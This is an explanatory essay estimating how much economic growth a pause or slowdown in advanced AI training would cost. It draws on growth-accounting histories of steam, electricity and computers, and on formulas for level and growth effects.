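# What the history of general purpose technologies implies about the growth cost of delaying advanced AI

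## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A general purpose technology is one that most of an economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries using it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Each took decades to raise national productivity, and economic historians have studied why at length. Their work is now relevant to AI policy. In the autumn of 2026, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies were arguing over whether to slow the development of more capable systems. Part of the argument was about how much economic growth a delay would cost, and whether that growth would be lost for good or arrive later.

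Matthew Barnett, a writer who favours accelerating AI, argues in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* that delay would have a high growth cost. Barnett says simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise growth rates at least tenfold. On this view, AI would then drive the vast majority of innovation, so stopping it would amount to stopping technology in general. Barnett compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but progress in most of the others came to depend on it.

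The history of electricity also supports a reply. According to an article in ProMarket, electricity could already power factories in 1882 and computers could simplify many tasks in the 1950s, but neither showed up in productivity statistics for decades because firms had to reorganise around them first. If reorganising is the slow part, waiting a few months or even a year for the next technology should reduce growth very little.

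If a delay moves invention, adoption and reorganisation all back by a year, the payoff also arrives a year later. The economy still loses a year of that payoff, even though the loss comes decades from now. The loss is small if the slow work of adoption and reorganisation continues during the delay, and whether it can continue depends on exactly what the policy stops.

### General purpose technologies and their complements

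The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the concept of a general purpose technology its standard form in 1995. In their account, quoted in David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), most such technologies are "enabling". They open up opportunities, but users have to work out the solutions. Manufacturers who installed electric motors, for example, saved some energy, but they also gained because electric power allowed a better factory design. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this "innovational complementarities", meaning that an advance in the core technology makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it.

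Complementary innovation, in the broad sense, covers the inventions, equipment, skills and new ways of organising work that users must add to a general purpose technology before they benefit from it. For a language model, that might mean software connecting it to a firm's records, staff who know when to distrust it, and a different division of labour in the office.

Richard Lipsey, Cliff Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw later proposed four criteria, which David and Wright consider the most carefully developed:

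- the technology has wide scope for improvement and elaboration;
- people can apply it across a broad range of uses;
- it can enter many different products and processes;
- it strongly complements other technologies, existing or potential.

Lipsey and colleagues used these criteria to compile a long list of technologies, from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and extended the concept to ways of organising work, such as mass production. David and Wright worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since history may be too short for so many separate revolutions. The worry applies to AI too, because a technology can meet the criteria without bringing a large economic benefit. Lasers and electricity are both on the list, but electricity did far more for living standards. The criteria are more useful for identifying what a halt in AI training would damage. It would suspend improvement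 of the core technology, but firms could still find new uses for existing models and build complements around them.

Economists look for the gains from a general purpose technology in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. If output grows by 3 percent in a year and combined inputs by 2 percent, total factor productivity has grown by about 1 percent. A rise in this measure does not show what caused it. David and Wright link the surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to electrification, but also to a steep rise in wages after mass immigration ended and a good climate for investment.

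Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again as the last users join. If a technology takes 20 years to spread from 10 to 90 percent of firms along the usual logistic curve, its share grows by about 0.2 percentage points in the year after it reaches 1 percent, and by about 5.5 points in a year around the halfway mark. A one-year standstill would therefore be conspicuous near the halfway mark but almost invisible at 1 percent. Productivity lags further behind, because a firm that has bought the technology may need years to reorganise around it.

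### What people mean by a delay

Proposals to delay AI range from a wait of some weeks to a stop of many years, and they restrict different activities.

The mildest form of delay is a waiting period between model generations. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants a slower pace. Lifland (2026) reproduces the relevant passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Under the proposal, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, the most advanced of their time, for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". A regulator could lengthen the period. This would restrict the use of AI to speed up the building of better AI, but the passage does not bar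 the company from selling the new model to customers during the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates the effect of the longer wait if it began in January 2027 and companies applied it to every incremental improvement. The median delay is about two months for the full automation of AI research, and about 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar figure for superintelligence. They explain that the delay is not longer because researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's own modelling of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent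 estimates would be.

A policy can also delay capabilities by much less than its calendar length, so estimates of a pause's growth cost should use the delay in capabilities. Anthropic put off pre-training its next model, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland's modelling suggests that this step pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. Research at the company continued, so most of the six weeks was not lost.

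Halting training for a year or more is a much bigger step. The 2023 open letter quoted in Reason (2023) called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The AI Futures Project wants to pause all AI research and development as soon as possible, and it thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risks very small.

Some proposals would slow training without stopping it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the runaway phase of AI improving AI, by a year. In their illustration, reallocating the freed computing power raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. Users would get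 more access to existing AI while they waited for better models, which might offset some of the lost growth in the short run.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the idea is good but not as good as other ways of pacing AI development. One weakness is that models can improve a lot after pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pre-training results were roughly equal. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A ban on "training" is therefore far more restrictive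 if it covers reinforcement learning than if it covers only pre-training.

A freeze on use would keep people from adopting models that already exist. It would interrupt the kind of reorganising that took so long with electricity and computers. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic recently did something similar on a small scale when it paused the general release of new frontier models, so customers have to use older ones. "Pause" best describes the halt in training, so here it means a temporary halt or sharp slowdown in training more capable models while existing models stay in use.

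### What continues when only training stops

Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, describes this case in useful detail. Charlie Guthmann imagines that frontier training stops or slows heavily, and that anyone can download the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of something as strong as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra. People could still:

- fine-tune the models, adjusting their weights each year with, say, a hundredth of the computing power that went into the original training;
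- improve the harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, and the interfaces through which other programs call on it;
- build new company structures and workflows;
- run the models more efficiently, through better caching and better use of data centres.

Guthmann asks how much a pause would reduce growth in GDP and in AI capabilities over one year, five years and longer, but gives no estimate, having found no great analysis of the question. Nearly everything on the list is complementary innovation, the kind of work that delayed earlier general purpose technologies, and it would continue throughout the pause. The free weights make this scenario a favorable one. A government could instead halt training without releasing any weights, which would leave users dependent on the prices and terms of a few companies.

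Barnett's comparison looks different beside this list, because halting AI training is closer to freezing the design of the dynamo, the electric generator, in a particular year while factories go on buying dynamos. That would have done harm too. David and Wright find that factory electrification gained momentum only after 1914–1917, when the price of power from utilities fell substantially in real terms, thanks in part to large central power stations and wider transmission networks. Factory owners stuck with the equipment of 1880 would have had much less reason to rebuild. Yet David and Wright also attribute much of the slow adoption to old plants that still worked and were unprofitable to replace, and better generators alone would not have removed that obstacle. The analogy does not show whether the models of 2026 are more like the dynamos of 1880 or those of 1920.

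### The facts that would decide the matter

The size of the gain is very uncertain. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, consider three scenarios to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by that year. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. If the extreme scenario came a year late, output would be more than a tenth lower than without the delay, once the boom would have begun. For the modest scenario, the shortfall would be under half a percent. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely, although they expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively. The gain also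 depends on whether AI lifts output once to a higher path (a level effect) or keeps the growth rate itself higher (a growth effect).

On timing, Moll and Imas expect "long and variable lags", and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes a similar view. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. If AI becomes able to redesign a firm's work by itself, it will supply some of its own complements, and electricity will be a much weaker precedent. But if adoption stays slow, firms will have more work left to do on adopting existing AI, which they could continue during a pause.

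Training dependence is the share of AI's future economic gain that needs models not yet trained. Barnett's argument requires this share to be high. A reader commenting on the essay puts it much lower, expecting growth comfortably above 5 percent a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped at 2027 levels, because engineers would keep adapting it to robots and other uses. The reader also expects robots to replace at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030. A reply to the comment rejects that forecast and adds that many pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which robot developers also need for training. Both sides are offering hunches, but the point about chips is a good one, because it makes training dependence depend partly on how a pause is written. A limit on chips would slow robotics, while a limit on training language models might barely affect it.

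Last, after a pause the economy might grow faster for a while and return towards the path it would have followed (catch-up), or it might stay a fixed percentage below that path for ever (a permanent gap). Some catch-up might be expected because firms could use the pause to reorganise, and AI companies could use a limit on pre-training to look for better training methods. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised this second possibility as a drawback of such limits. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) warns that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter" from which it would be hard to restart, because AI progress depends on investment and investment depends on momentum. There is little evidence for this so far. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, but a short delay at one company is a poor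 test of how investors would respond to a long general halt.

Even if the economy later caught up fully, it would not recover the output lost in the meantime or help the people who needed that output then. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues for speed largely because it would benefit people alive today, including through faster medical progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing down but acknowledges this harm. Amodei's father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later.

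## How to calculate what a delay costs

Suppose a pause delays AI's whole contribution to the economy by D years and changes nothing else. The cost then depends on how long AI would raise productivity growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before, which is a level effect. The paper contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo, and with the microscope, which made research itself more productive. Inventions of those two types can keep productivity growing faster for much longer.

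### A one-time rise in output

Suppose AI eventually raises output by a fraction λ above the path it would otherwise have followed. For illustration, λ can be 20 percent, which is close to an estimate by the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises their estimate. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and they produce about 60 percent of the economy's value, output ends up 18 percent higher.

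In the simplest case, the whole gain arrives at once, after a productivity lag of L years. A one-year delay means that output lacks the extra 20 percent for one year, after which the delayed and undelayed paths are identical. The loss is a fifth of a year's output, or λ × D.

Gradual adoption gives the same total. If the gain builds up evenly over 20 years, the delayed economy loses 1 percent of output in each of those years, which again adds up to 20 percent. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve that takes 20 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, the loss starts near zero, peaks at about 1.1 percent and then fades, but still adds up to 20 percent. The shape doesn't matter because a delay of D years adds D years at today's level and, over any period long enough for adoption to finish, removes D years at the final level, while everything in between still happens, only later. Philosopher Toby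 Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* derives the general version, in which the value of a small shift is roughly the final level minus the present level, multiplied by the length of the shift. The paper is about the value of humanity's whole future, not GDP, but the geometry is the same.

That sum counts a 1 percent shortfall equally whether it falls in 2030 or 2050. To get a present value we need a discount rate, the rate at which a future dollar counts for less than one today. The economy also grows, so the same percentage of output is more dollars later on. Let ρ be the discount rate minus baseline growth. If the gain arrives all at once, the loss as a share of one year's output today is

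λ × [(1 − e^(−ρD)) / ρ] × e^(−ρL)

The term in square brackets is the length of the delay, slightly reduced by discounting within it. For one year at ρ = 2 percent, it is 0.99. The last term discounts the loss because the loss lies L years away. With λ = 20 percent and D = 1, the loss is about 18 percent of a year's output for a lag of 5 years and 12 percent for a lag of 25 years. For the United States, with output of around $30.6 trillion a year, that is about $5.5 trillion and $3.7 trillion respectively. The argument that slow reorganisation makes the loss from waiting small is therefore only partly right, because 20 more years of lag reduce the loss by just a third.

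How much the lag matters depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Loss with a 5-year lag | Loss with a 25-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 20 percent of a year's output | 19 percent |
| 2 percent | 18 percent | 12 percent |
| 4 percent | 16 percent | 7 percent |

*Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson 2022) takes a position like the one in the top row. It discounts future welfare by only 0.2 percent a year, to allow for the chance that a disaster such as extinction cuts off the benefits. It also assumes that a 10 percent rise in income is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, so we can compare percentage losses across generations without a further discount for later generations being richer. Under these assumptions, a 50-year lag reduces the value of research by only about a tenth.

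Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, discounts future benefits for a different reason in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023). He assumes that each year there is some chance that past trends will stop being a guide to the future, for instance because transformative AI brings explosive growth, and he excludes benefits after that point. This works for valuing ordinary science, but I would not apply it to an AI pause. Clancy's baseline model assumes that the policy doesn't affect the chance of such a break, while much of what an AI pause would do is change when the break happens.

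### A lasting rise in the growth rate

Now suppose AI raises the economy's growth rate from g0 to g1 and the higher rate lasts. Without a delay, output grows at g1 throughout. With one, it grows at g0 for D years and only then at g1. From then on the two economies grow equally fast, so the delayed one stays behind by a constant fraction:

permanent gap = 1 − e^(−(g1 − g0)D)

If advanced AI would raise growth from 2 to 4 percent a year, a one-year delay leaves the economy about 2 percent poorer in every later year. An economy growing at 4 percent takes about six months to grow by 2 percent, so it reaches each level of output about half a year later than it would have without the delay. The lag is less than a full year because the economy still grows at 2 percent during the delay. In general, the lag is D(g1 − g0)/g1 years, where D is the length of the delay in years, g0 is the growth rate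 without advanced AI, and g1 is the growth rate with it.

Someone who calls the gains "postponed" and someone who calls output "permanently lower" may therefore be describing the same fact in different units. Similarly, a train running half an hour late at a steady speed stays a fixed number of kilometres behind schedule for the rest of the trip. With a level effect, AI's contribution also runs D years late, but it eventually stops growing, and from then on the delay no longer lowers output.

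Any rise in growth would probably be gradual, as Moll and Imas expect. This affects when the output gap from a delay opens, but not its final size. If growth climbs evenly from 2 to 4 percent over ten years, a one-year delay lowers growth by 0.2 percentage points in each year of the climb. Output ends up 2 percent lower, the same gap as if growth had jumped all at once.

Moll and Imas also recommend first estimating how much richer we will be at some future date, and then working out the growth rate that implies. Being twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Against a 2 percent baseline, reaching that rate a year later would permanently cost 2.6 percent of output. Being ten times as rich in 15 years takes growth of 16.6 percent a year, and the same delay would cost about 12.5 percent of output and put the economy roughly ten months behind. People who disagree about the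 cost of a pause often disagree mostly about how much richer they expect us to be.

The losses from a permanent gap in output never stop, so their total depends on the time horizon and the discount rate. If growth after AI and the discount rate are both 4 percent, each future year adds the same amount to the present value of the loss, about 2 percent of a year's output today. The total is about half a year's output over 25 years and about two years' output over 100 years. Any single dollar figure for a growth effect depends on either a limited time horizon or a discount rate higher than the growth rate, and it helps to know which before comparing it with another figure.

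It is also hard to tell from a forecast whether it describes a level effect or a growth effect. Many of the forecasts that Cunningham collects are for extra annual growth over a decade or so, and a level effect also raises annual growth while it is still spreading. Goldman Sachs, for example, estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over ten years. Under either effect, a one-year delay would leave productivity about 1.5 percent lower for most of the decade. This gap would last under a growth effect, but under a level effect it would close in the eleventh year, when the delayed economy gets the last of its gains. A scenario by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek includes both effects, with growth one percentage point higher on top of the 18 percent level gain. A year's delay then costs 18 percent of one year's output,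 plus 1 percent of output in every year after that. After 18 years, the 1 percent losses add up to as much as the initial 18 percent loss, measured in shares of annual output.

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general purpose technology and an invention that makes research cheaper, so they expect higher productivity growth. In their account, a general purpose technology's effect on growth doesn't fade as the light bulb's did, because each improvement sets off a new round of adoption. If that is right, a pause in training stops the improvements that would make AI's effect last longer than a one-time rise in the level of productivity. A temporary pause is still only a delay, provided improvement resumes at its old pace.

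### Catch-up, training dependence and lasting damage

A real pause would not be a pure delay, and three adjustments matter most.

If catch-up recovers c of the lost years, D becomes D − c in both formulas. A one-year pause with six months recovered costs half as much as one with no catch-up, or 10 percent of a year's output in the level example and a permanent gap of 1 percent in the growth example. This assumes the recovery comes before the payoff would have arrived. Later catch-up can close the gap but doesn't recover the output already lost.

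The economics of research gives a reason to expect catch-up after a delay, even if firms and researchers make no good use of the pause. Davidson considers a temporary boost to research that leaves later research spending unchanged. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, the boost uses up some of the easier ideas, so later researchers make less progress and the percentage gain in productivity shrinks towards zero. By the same reasoning, an economy that has fallen behind has easier ideas left to find, so it grows a little faster.

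The economy recovers from a delay slowly. Davidson uses an estimate that each doubling of productivity makes new ideas about five times as hard to find. A 1 percent shortfall in productivity then makes ideas about 2.4 percent easier to find. If productivity normally grows by 1 percent a year, half the shortfall disappears in about 29 years. This assumes that the delay doesn't affect research effort. If AI would have done much of the research, a delay also reduces research effort, and the economy may recover more slowly or not at all.

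The loss also depends on training dependence, φ, the share of the gain that needs new models. The term comes from Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), which applies it to AI's near-term economic value and tries values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. If the rest of the gain arrives on schedule, the undiscounted loss from a level effect becomes φ × λ × (D − c). With λ = 20 percent, a one-year delay and no catch-up, the loss is 5, 10 or 16 percent of a year's output. In the growth formula, φ multiplies g1 − g0, which reduces the permanent gap from 2 percent to about 0.5, 1 or 1.6 percent.

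Multiplying by φ treats gains from existing models and gains from future ones as separate, which is too simple. A firm that expects much better models in a year may put off redesigning its work around today's, so a pause could lead some firms to adopt current models sooner. φ should also be higher for a ten-year pause than for a six-month one. The work on Guthmann's list, such as fine-tuning and new workflows, could keep productivity growing for some years after training stopped, but without better models it would presumably run into diminishing returns.

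Lasting damage has the opposite effect from catch-up, because progress resumes after the pause at a slower pace than before. Ord distinguishes delays, which move the path of progress later, from slow-downs, which stretch it out. Bayesian Investor models both. Training resumes under regulation, and AI then progresses at 75, 50 or 30 percent of the rate it would have had without regulation. If s is that share and the pause lasts D years, then T years after the pause ends AI is D + (1 − s)T years behind. Ten years after a one-year pause, AI is 3.5, 6 or 8 years behind.

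A slow-down can easily cause a larger loss than the pause before it. In the growth example, if s = 0.5 and this halves AI's contribution to growth from two percentage points to one, the 2 percent gap left by the pause widens by about 1 percent a year and reaches about 11 percent after ten years. In the level example, if the gain was due in five years and depends entirely on further training, it now arrives after eleven years, because the pause takes one year and five years' worth of progress at half speed takes ten. The undiscounted loss is 120 percent of a year's output, six times the loss from the pause alone.

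The slower progress in Bayesian Investor's scenarios comes from regulation after the pause, and a government might have introduced the same rules without pausing first. The slowdown counts as a cost of the pause only to the extent that the pause made the rules more likely or stricter, or did other harm, such as breaking up research teams or scaring off investors.

### A trillion dollars for a little progress

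Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, has drawn on Matt Clancy's article *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* to argue that slowing AI is costly. Clancy supposes that faster technological progress raises the growth of American income per person from 2 percent to 2.1 percent for a single year. Growth then returns to 2 percent, but income stays higher than it would have been. The extra 0.1 percent is worth $90 a person, or $30.6 billion a year for 340 million people. An average American has about 25 working years left, and over 25 years the extra income comes to $765 billion, undiscounted.

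Clancy then adds health. Life expectancy has been rising by about 0.1 years per year, so 5 percent more progress for one year would add 1.8 days to each life. At $282,000 for a year of life, the low end of the US health department's range, that is worth $479 billion and brings the total to about $1.2 trillion. Clancy acknowledges shortcuts, such as ignoring population change and people not yet born, but a fuller model described in Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) gives about the same figure. That model projects incomes over 300 years and converts the gain into cash paid out today.

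The calculation can also be reversed to estimate what a year of slower progress costs, which is a fair use of it if AI has a growth effect. The extra 0.1 percent is (g1 − g0) × D, with a growth difference of 0.1 percentage points and a delay of one year. If AI would have added two percentage points to growth, the lost income over 25 years is about twenty times as large, or $15 trillion. Krier's conclusion would then be, if anything, too mild. Clancy's earlier model of a one-year pause in all science has the same structure but adds a lag, so growth dips for one year, some years after the pause. Clancy estimates the loss at about 0.25 percent of income in every later year.

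For a technology with only a level effect, the $765 billion figure overstates the cost of a one-year delay by a factor of 25. A technology that permanently raises output by 0.1 percent is worth $765 billion over 25 years, compared with never having it. If it arrives a year late, people go without it for one year and lose $30.6 billion. The runner analogy doesn't apply here because output still reaches the same level once the technology arrives.

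If catch-up is slow, as Davidson's model implies, the loss is much closer to the high figure. If the 0.1 percent shortfall shrinks by 2.4 percent of its size each year, the income loss over 25 years is about $575 billion. Krier's argument can therefore hold even with some catch-up, but it depends on a lost year of AI development being a lost year of progress in general, with no ceiling that the delayed economy eventually reaches too. Clancy's article assumes this about progress and was not written to show it about AI.

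The formulas above also assume that the date of humanity's end doesn't depend on how fast we progress. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* points out that if the date is fixed, moving progress forward by a year swaps a year at today's quality of life for one at the final, presumably higher, quality. A delay does the reverse. But if progress itself brings about the end, for instance through a dangerous invention, then moving progress forward also brings the end forward, and humanity loses a year without gaining a better one. A delay would then add a year. Ord doesn't claim to know which case is ours, but notes that if the final years would be ten times as good as the present, a 10 percent chance of a fixed end date is enough to make faster progress worthwhile on average.

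## How long steam, electricity and computers took to raise national productivity

The formulas for the cost of a delay depend on how much a general purpose technology eventually raised output and how long that took. Growth accounting gives rough answers for steam in Britain and for electricity and computers in the United States. It divides growth in output per worker into the contributions of labour, capital and total factor productivity, and it can also separate out the contribution of a single technology.

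That share has two parts. Workers have more of the new equipment to work with, which economists call capital deepening, and the industry that supplies the technology becomes more efficient. Each part counts in proportion to its size in the economy. Take British railways, which ran entirely on steam. Between 1850 and 1870, railway profits were 2.1 percent of GDP, and railway capital per worker grew by 5.9 percent a year. Railway output was 4 percent of GDP, and the railways' total factor productivity grew by 3.5 percent a year. Their contribution to the growth of British output per worker was therefore:

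0.021 × 5.9 + 0.040 × 3.5 = 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.26 percentage points a year

Much of the delay before a new technology raises national productivity occurs because the technology starts as a tiny part of the economy. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) estimates that railways added only 0.16 percentage points to growth in 1830–50, even though railway capital per worker grew by almost 23 percent a year.

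### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, when mines were already using an older design that used much more fuel. Steam then spread slowly. In 1800, Britain got 35,000 horsepower from steam and 120,000 from water. Steam did not match water until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. By 1907, steam supplied 9.7 million horsepower.

Crafts published the standard estimates of steam's contribution in 2004 and repeats them in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020). Steam engines and railways together added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in 1760–1800 and 0.02 in 1800–30. They then added 0.20 points in 1830–50, 0.41 in 1850–70 and 0.31 in 1870–1910. The peak came nearly 100 years after Watt's patent. (The 2003 working paper had lower figures for the last two periods, 0.38 and 0.21, but the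 same peak.)

To turn this into a level effect, multiply each rate by the number of years it lasted:

0.01 × 40 + 0.02 × 30 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.41 × 20 + 0.31 × 40 = 25.6

With compounding, steam's contribution to growth raised British output per worker by about 29 percent by 1910. Half of that gain had arrived by about 1869, a century after Watt's patent.

The period from 1800 to 1830 is the closest this history comes to a pause in which the core technology stands still while people keep using it. A horsepower of steam in a Lancashire textile mill cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. British industry more than quadrupled its steam horsepower in that time, yet steam contributed almost nothing to national productivity. The large gains came after engineers learned to build reliable high-pressure engines, which became economical in textile mills in the 1840s. The yearly cost of a horsepower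 fell to £13.40 by 1850 and £8 by 1870. Work that took 30 pounds of coal with the design before Watt's took 12.5 pounds with his engine and 5 with high-pressure engines, which needed only 2 by the early twentieth century.

Steam's long lag arose mainly because the engine wasn't good enough for decades and water power was cheaper for most users, rather than because firms were slow to reorganise. If engines had never improved on Watt's design, most of the 29 percent would probably never have come. In the terms used for AI, steam had high training dependence. The comparison is imperfect, because tin mines in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, were already adopting high-pressure engines during those years. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that users can always make good use of a pause by building complements, since how much they gain depends on how good the existing version is.

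### Electricity in the United States

The first commercial power stations opened in 1882, but factories were slow to reorganise around electricity, and total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent to nearly 80 percent. David and Wright, who document this surge, show that it was unusually broad, with productivity growth speeding up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing. The other branch, transport equipment, had already done exceptionally well in the decade before. They also find that capital became more productive in the industries that electrified more.

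The national effect was much smaller, since manufacturing produced only about a quarter of the economy's value. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, estimate that electricity added 0.10 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per worker in 1899–1919, 0.37 in 1919–29 and 0.20 in 1929–41. The figure for the 1920s includes 0.23 points of spillovers, which are gains to factories beyond the normal return on the electric motors they bought. The sum is:

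0.10 × 20 + 0.37 × 10 + 0.20 × 12 = 8.1

Electricity raised output per worker by about 8 percent by 1941, or 6 percent excluding spillovers. Half of the 8 percent gain had come by 1924, about 42 years after the first power stations.

The size of electricity's contribution is less certain than its timing. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) gives an earlier estimate of 0.54 percentage points a year over 1899–1929, which adds up to about 18 percent. We can also set a rough ceiling for the 1920s by crediting electricity with the whole acceleration in manufacturing productivity. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 5.3 percent a year in that decade, compared with 0.7 percent in 1889–1909. Manufacturing was a quarter of the economy, so an extra 4.6 points a year for ten years would make national output about 12 percent higher, three times what Crafts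 and Woltjer attribute to electricity in that decade.

Electricity was not the only cause of the surge, because the end of mass immigration had also made labour more expensive. More than a million Europeans a year arrived in the decade before 1914, but the war and then legislation in the early 1920s cut off the flow. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer, which suited the new electrified plants, where one unreliable worker could disrupt a whole line. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and expensive labour, which they see as largely independent developments. Higher wages alone were not enough, since British wages also jumped but productivity there accelerated much less. Still, the 1920s are a poor guide to what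 electricity would have done in a decade with cheap labour and little investment.

Other research suggests that electricity may not have dominated American growth. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, broke the economy into 38 industries and accounted better for rising education. They attribute about 14 percent of total factor productivity growth in the 1920s to electricity, including spillovers (0.23 of 1.63 percentage points a year). Over 1899–1941, the industries that contributed most were wholesale and retail trade, railways and farming. Some of these gains may have come indirectly from electricity or the motor vehicle, but there is no agreed method for measuring such spillovers, and Bakker and colleagues urge caution about their own spillover estimates.

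The economic historian Alexander Field has argued that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century. Bakker and colleagues dispute this, putting total factor productivity growth at 1.86 percent a year in 1929–41, below the 1.98 percent of 1948–60 and the 2.21 percent of 1960–73. On either view, national productivity grew faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s even as electricity's contribution was shrinking, so dating the arrival of electricity from the national total would give the wrong decade.

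Researchers also disagree about whether electricity was a general purpose technology. According to Petralia (2018), Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas concluded in 2004 that it was not, based on the patents of companies listed on the stock market in the 1920s. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017) also used patents and reached the opposite conclusion. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) argued that patents are the wrong tool for studying productivity, and found that electrification clearly raised energy productivity in the Swedish industries that used electricity for several purposes. The growth lost to a delay depends more on how much a technology raises productivity than on whether it counts as general purpose.

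*Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compares manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and finds no general productivity boost from the spread of electric power. The gains varied widely between countries. The American productivity surge, which much of the argument about AI relies on, may therefore be closer to a best case than a typical one.

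### Computers in the United States

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David answered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that offices might need as long to adapt to computers as factories had needed to adapt to electric power.

The analogy with electrification explains well why computers were slow to raise productivity, but it would have been a poor guide to when they would do so. David and Wright estimate that computers had spread about as far through the American economy in the late 1980s as electricity had through its factories around 1900. Factory productivity took off about 20 years later, and the same lag would have put the computer surge in the late 2000s. The surge actually began around 1995 and had ended by the late 2000s. In 1999, David and Wright had warned against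 using the history of the dynamo to make such forecasts. They argued that it shows a long delay is possible, but not that a surge must follow or what path it will take.

*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, by Crafts, argues that the true paradox is why economists expected so much of computers so soon, rather than the one Solow posed. Computers, together with software and telecommunications equipment, added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per worker in 1974–90, more than steam added in any period. That was half of the total growth in output per worker, which was 1.36 percent a year. Growth had slowed in the rest of the economy. Total factor productivity growth fell from 2.21 percent a year in 1960–73 to 0.48 percent in 1973–89.

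Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date the electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and the computer era from 1971, and find that productivity growth tended to be lower in both than at other times. Some growth models predict such a slump, because firms divert effort into learning the new technology while their old machines and skills lose value. If that is right, growth accounting attributes the early gains to computers but not the losses from the disruption. Delaying such a technology would then postpone the slump as well as the gains that follow, and the delayed economy might even be slightly ahead for the first few years.

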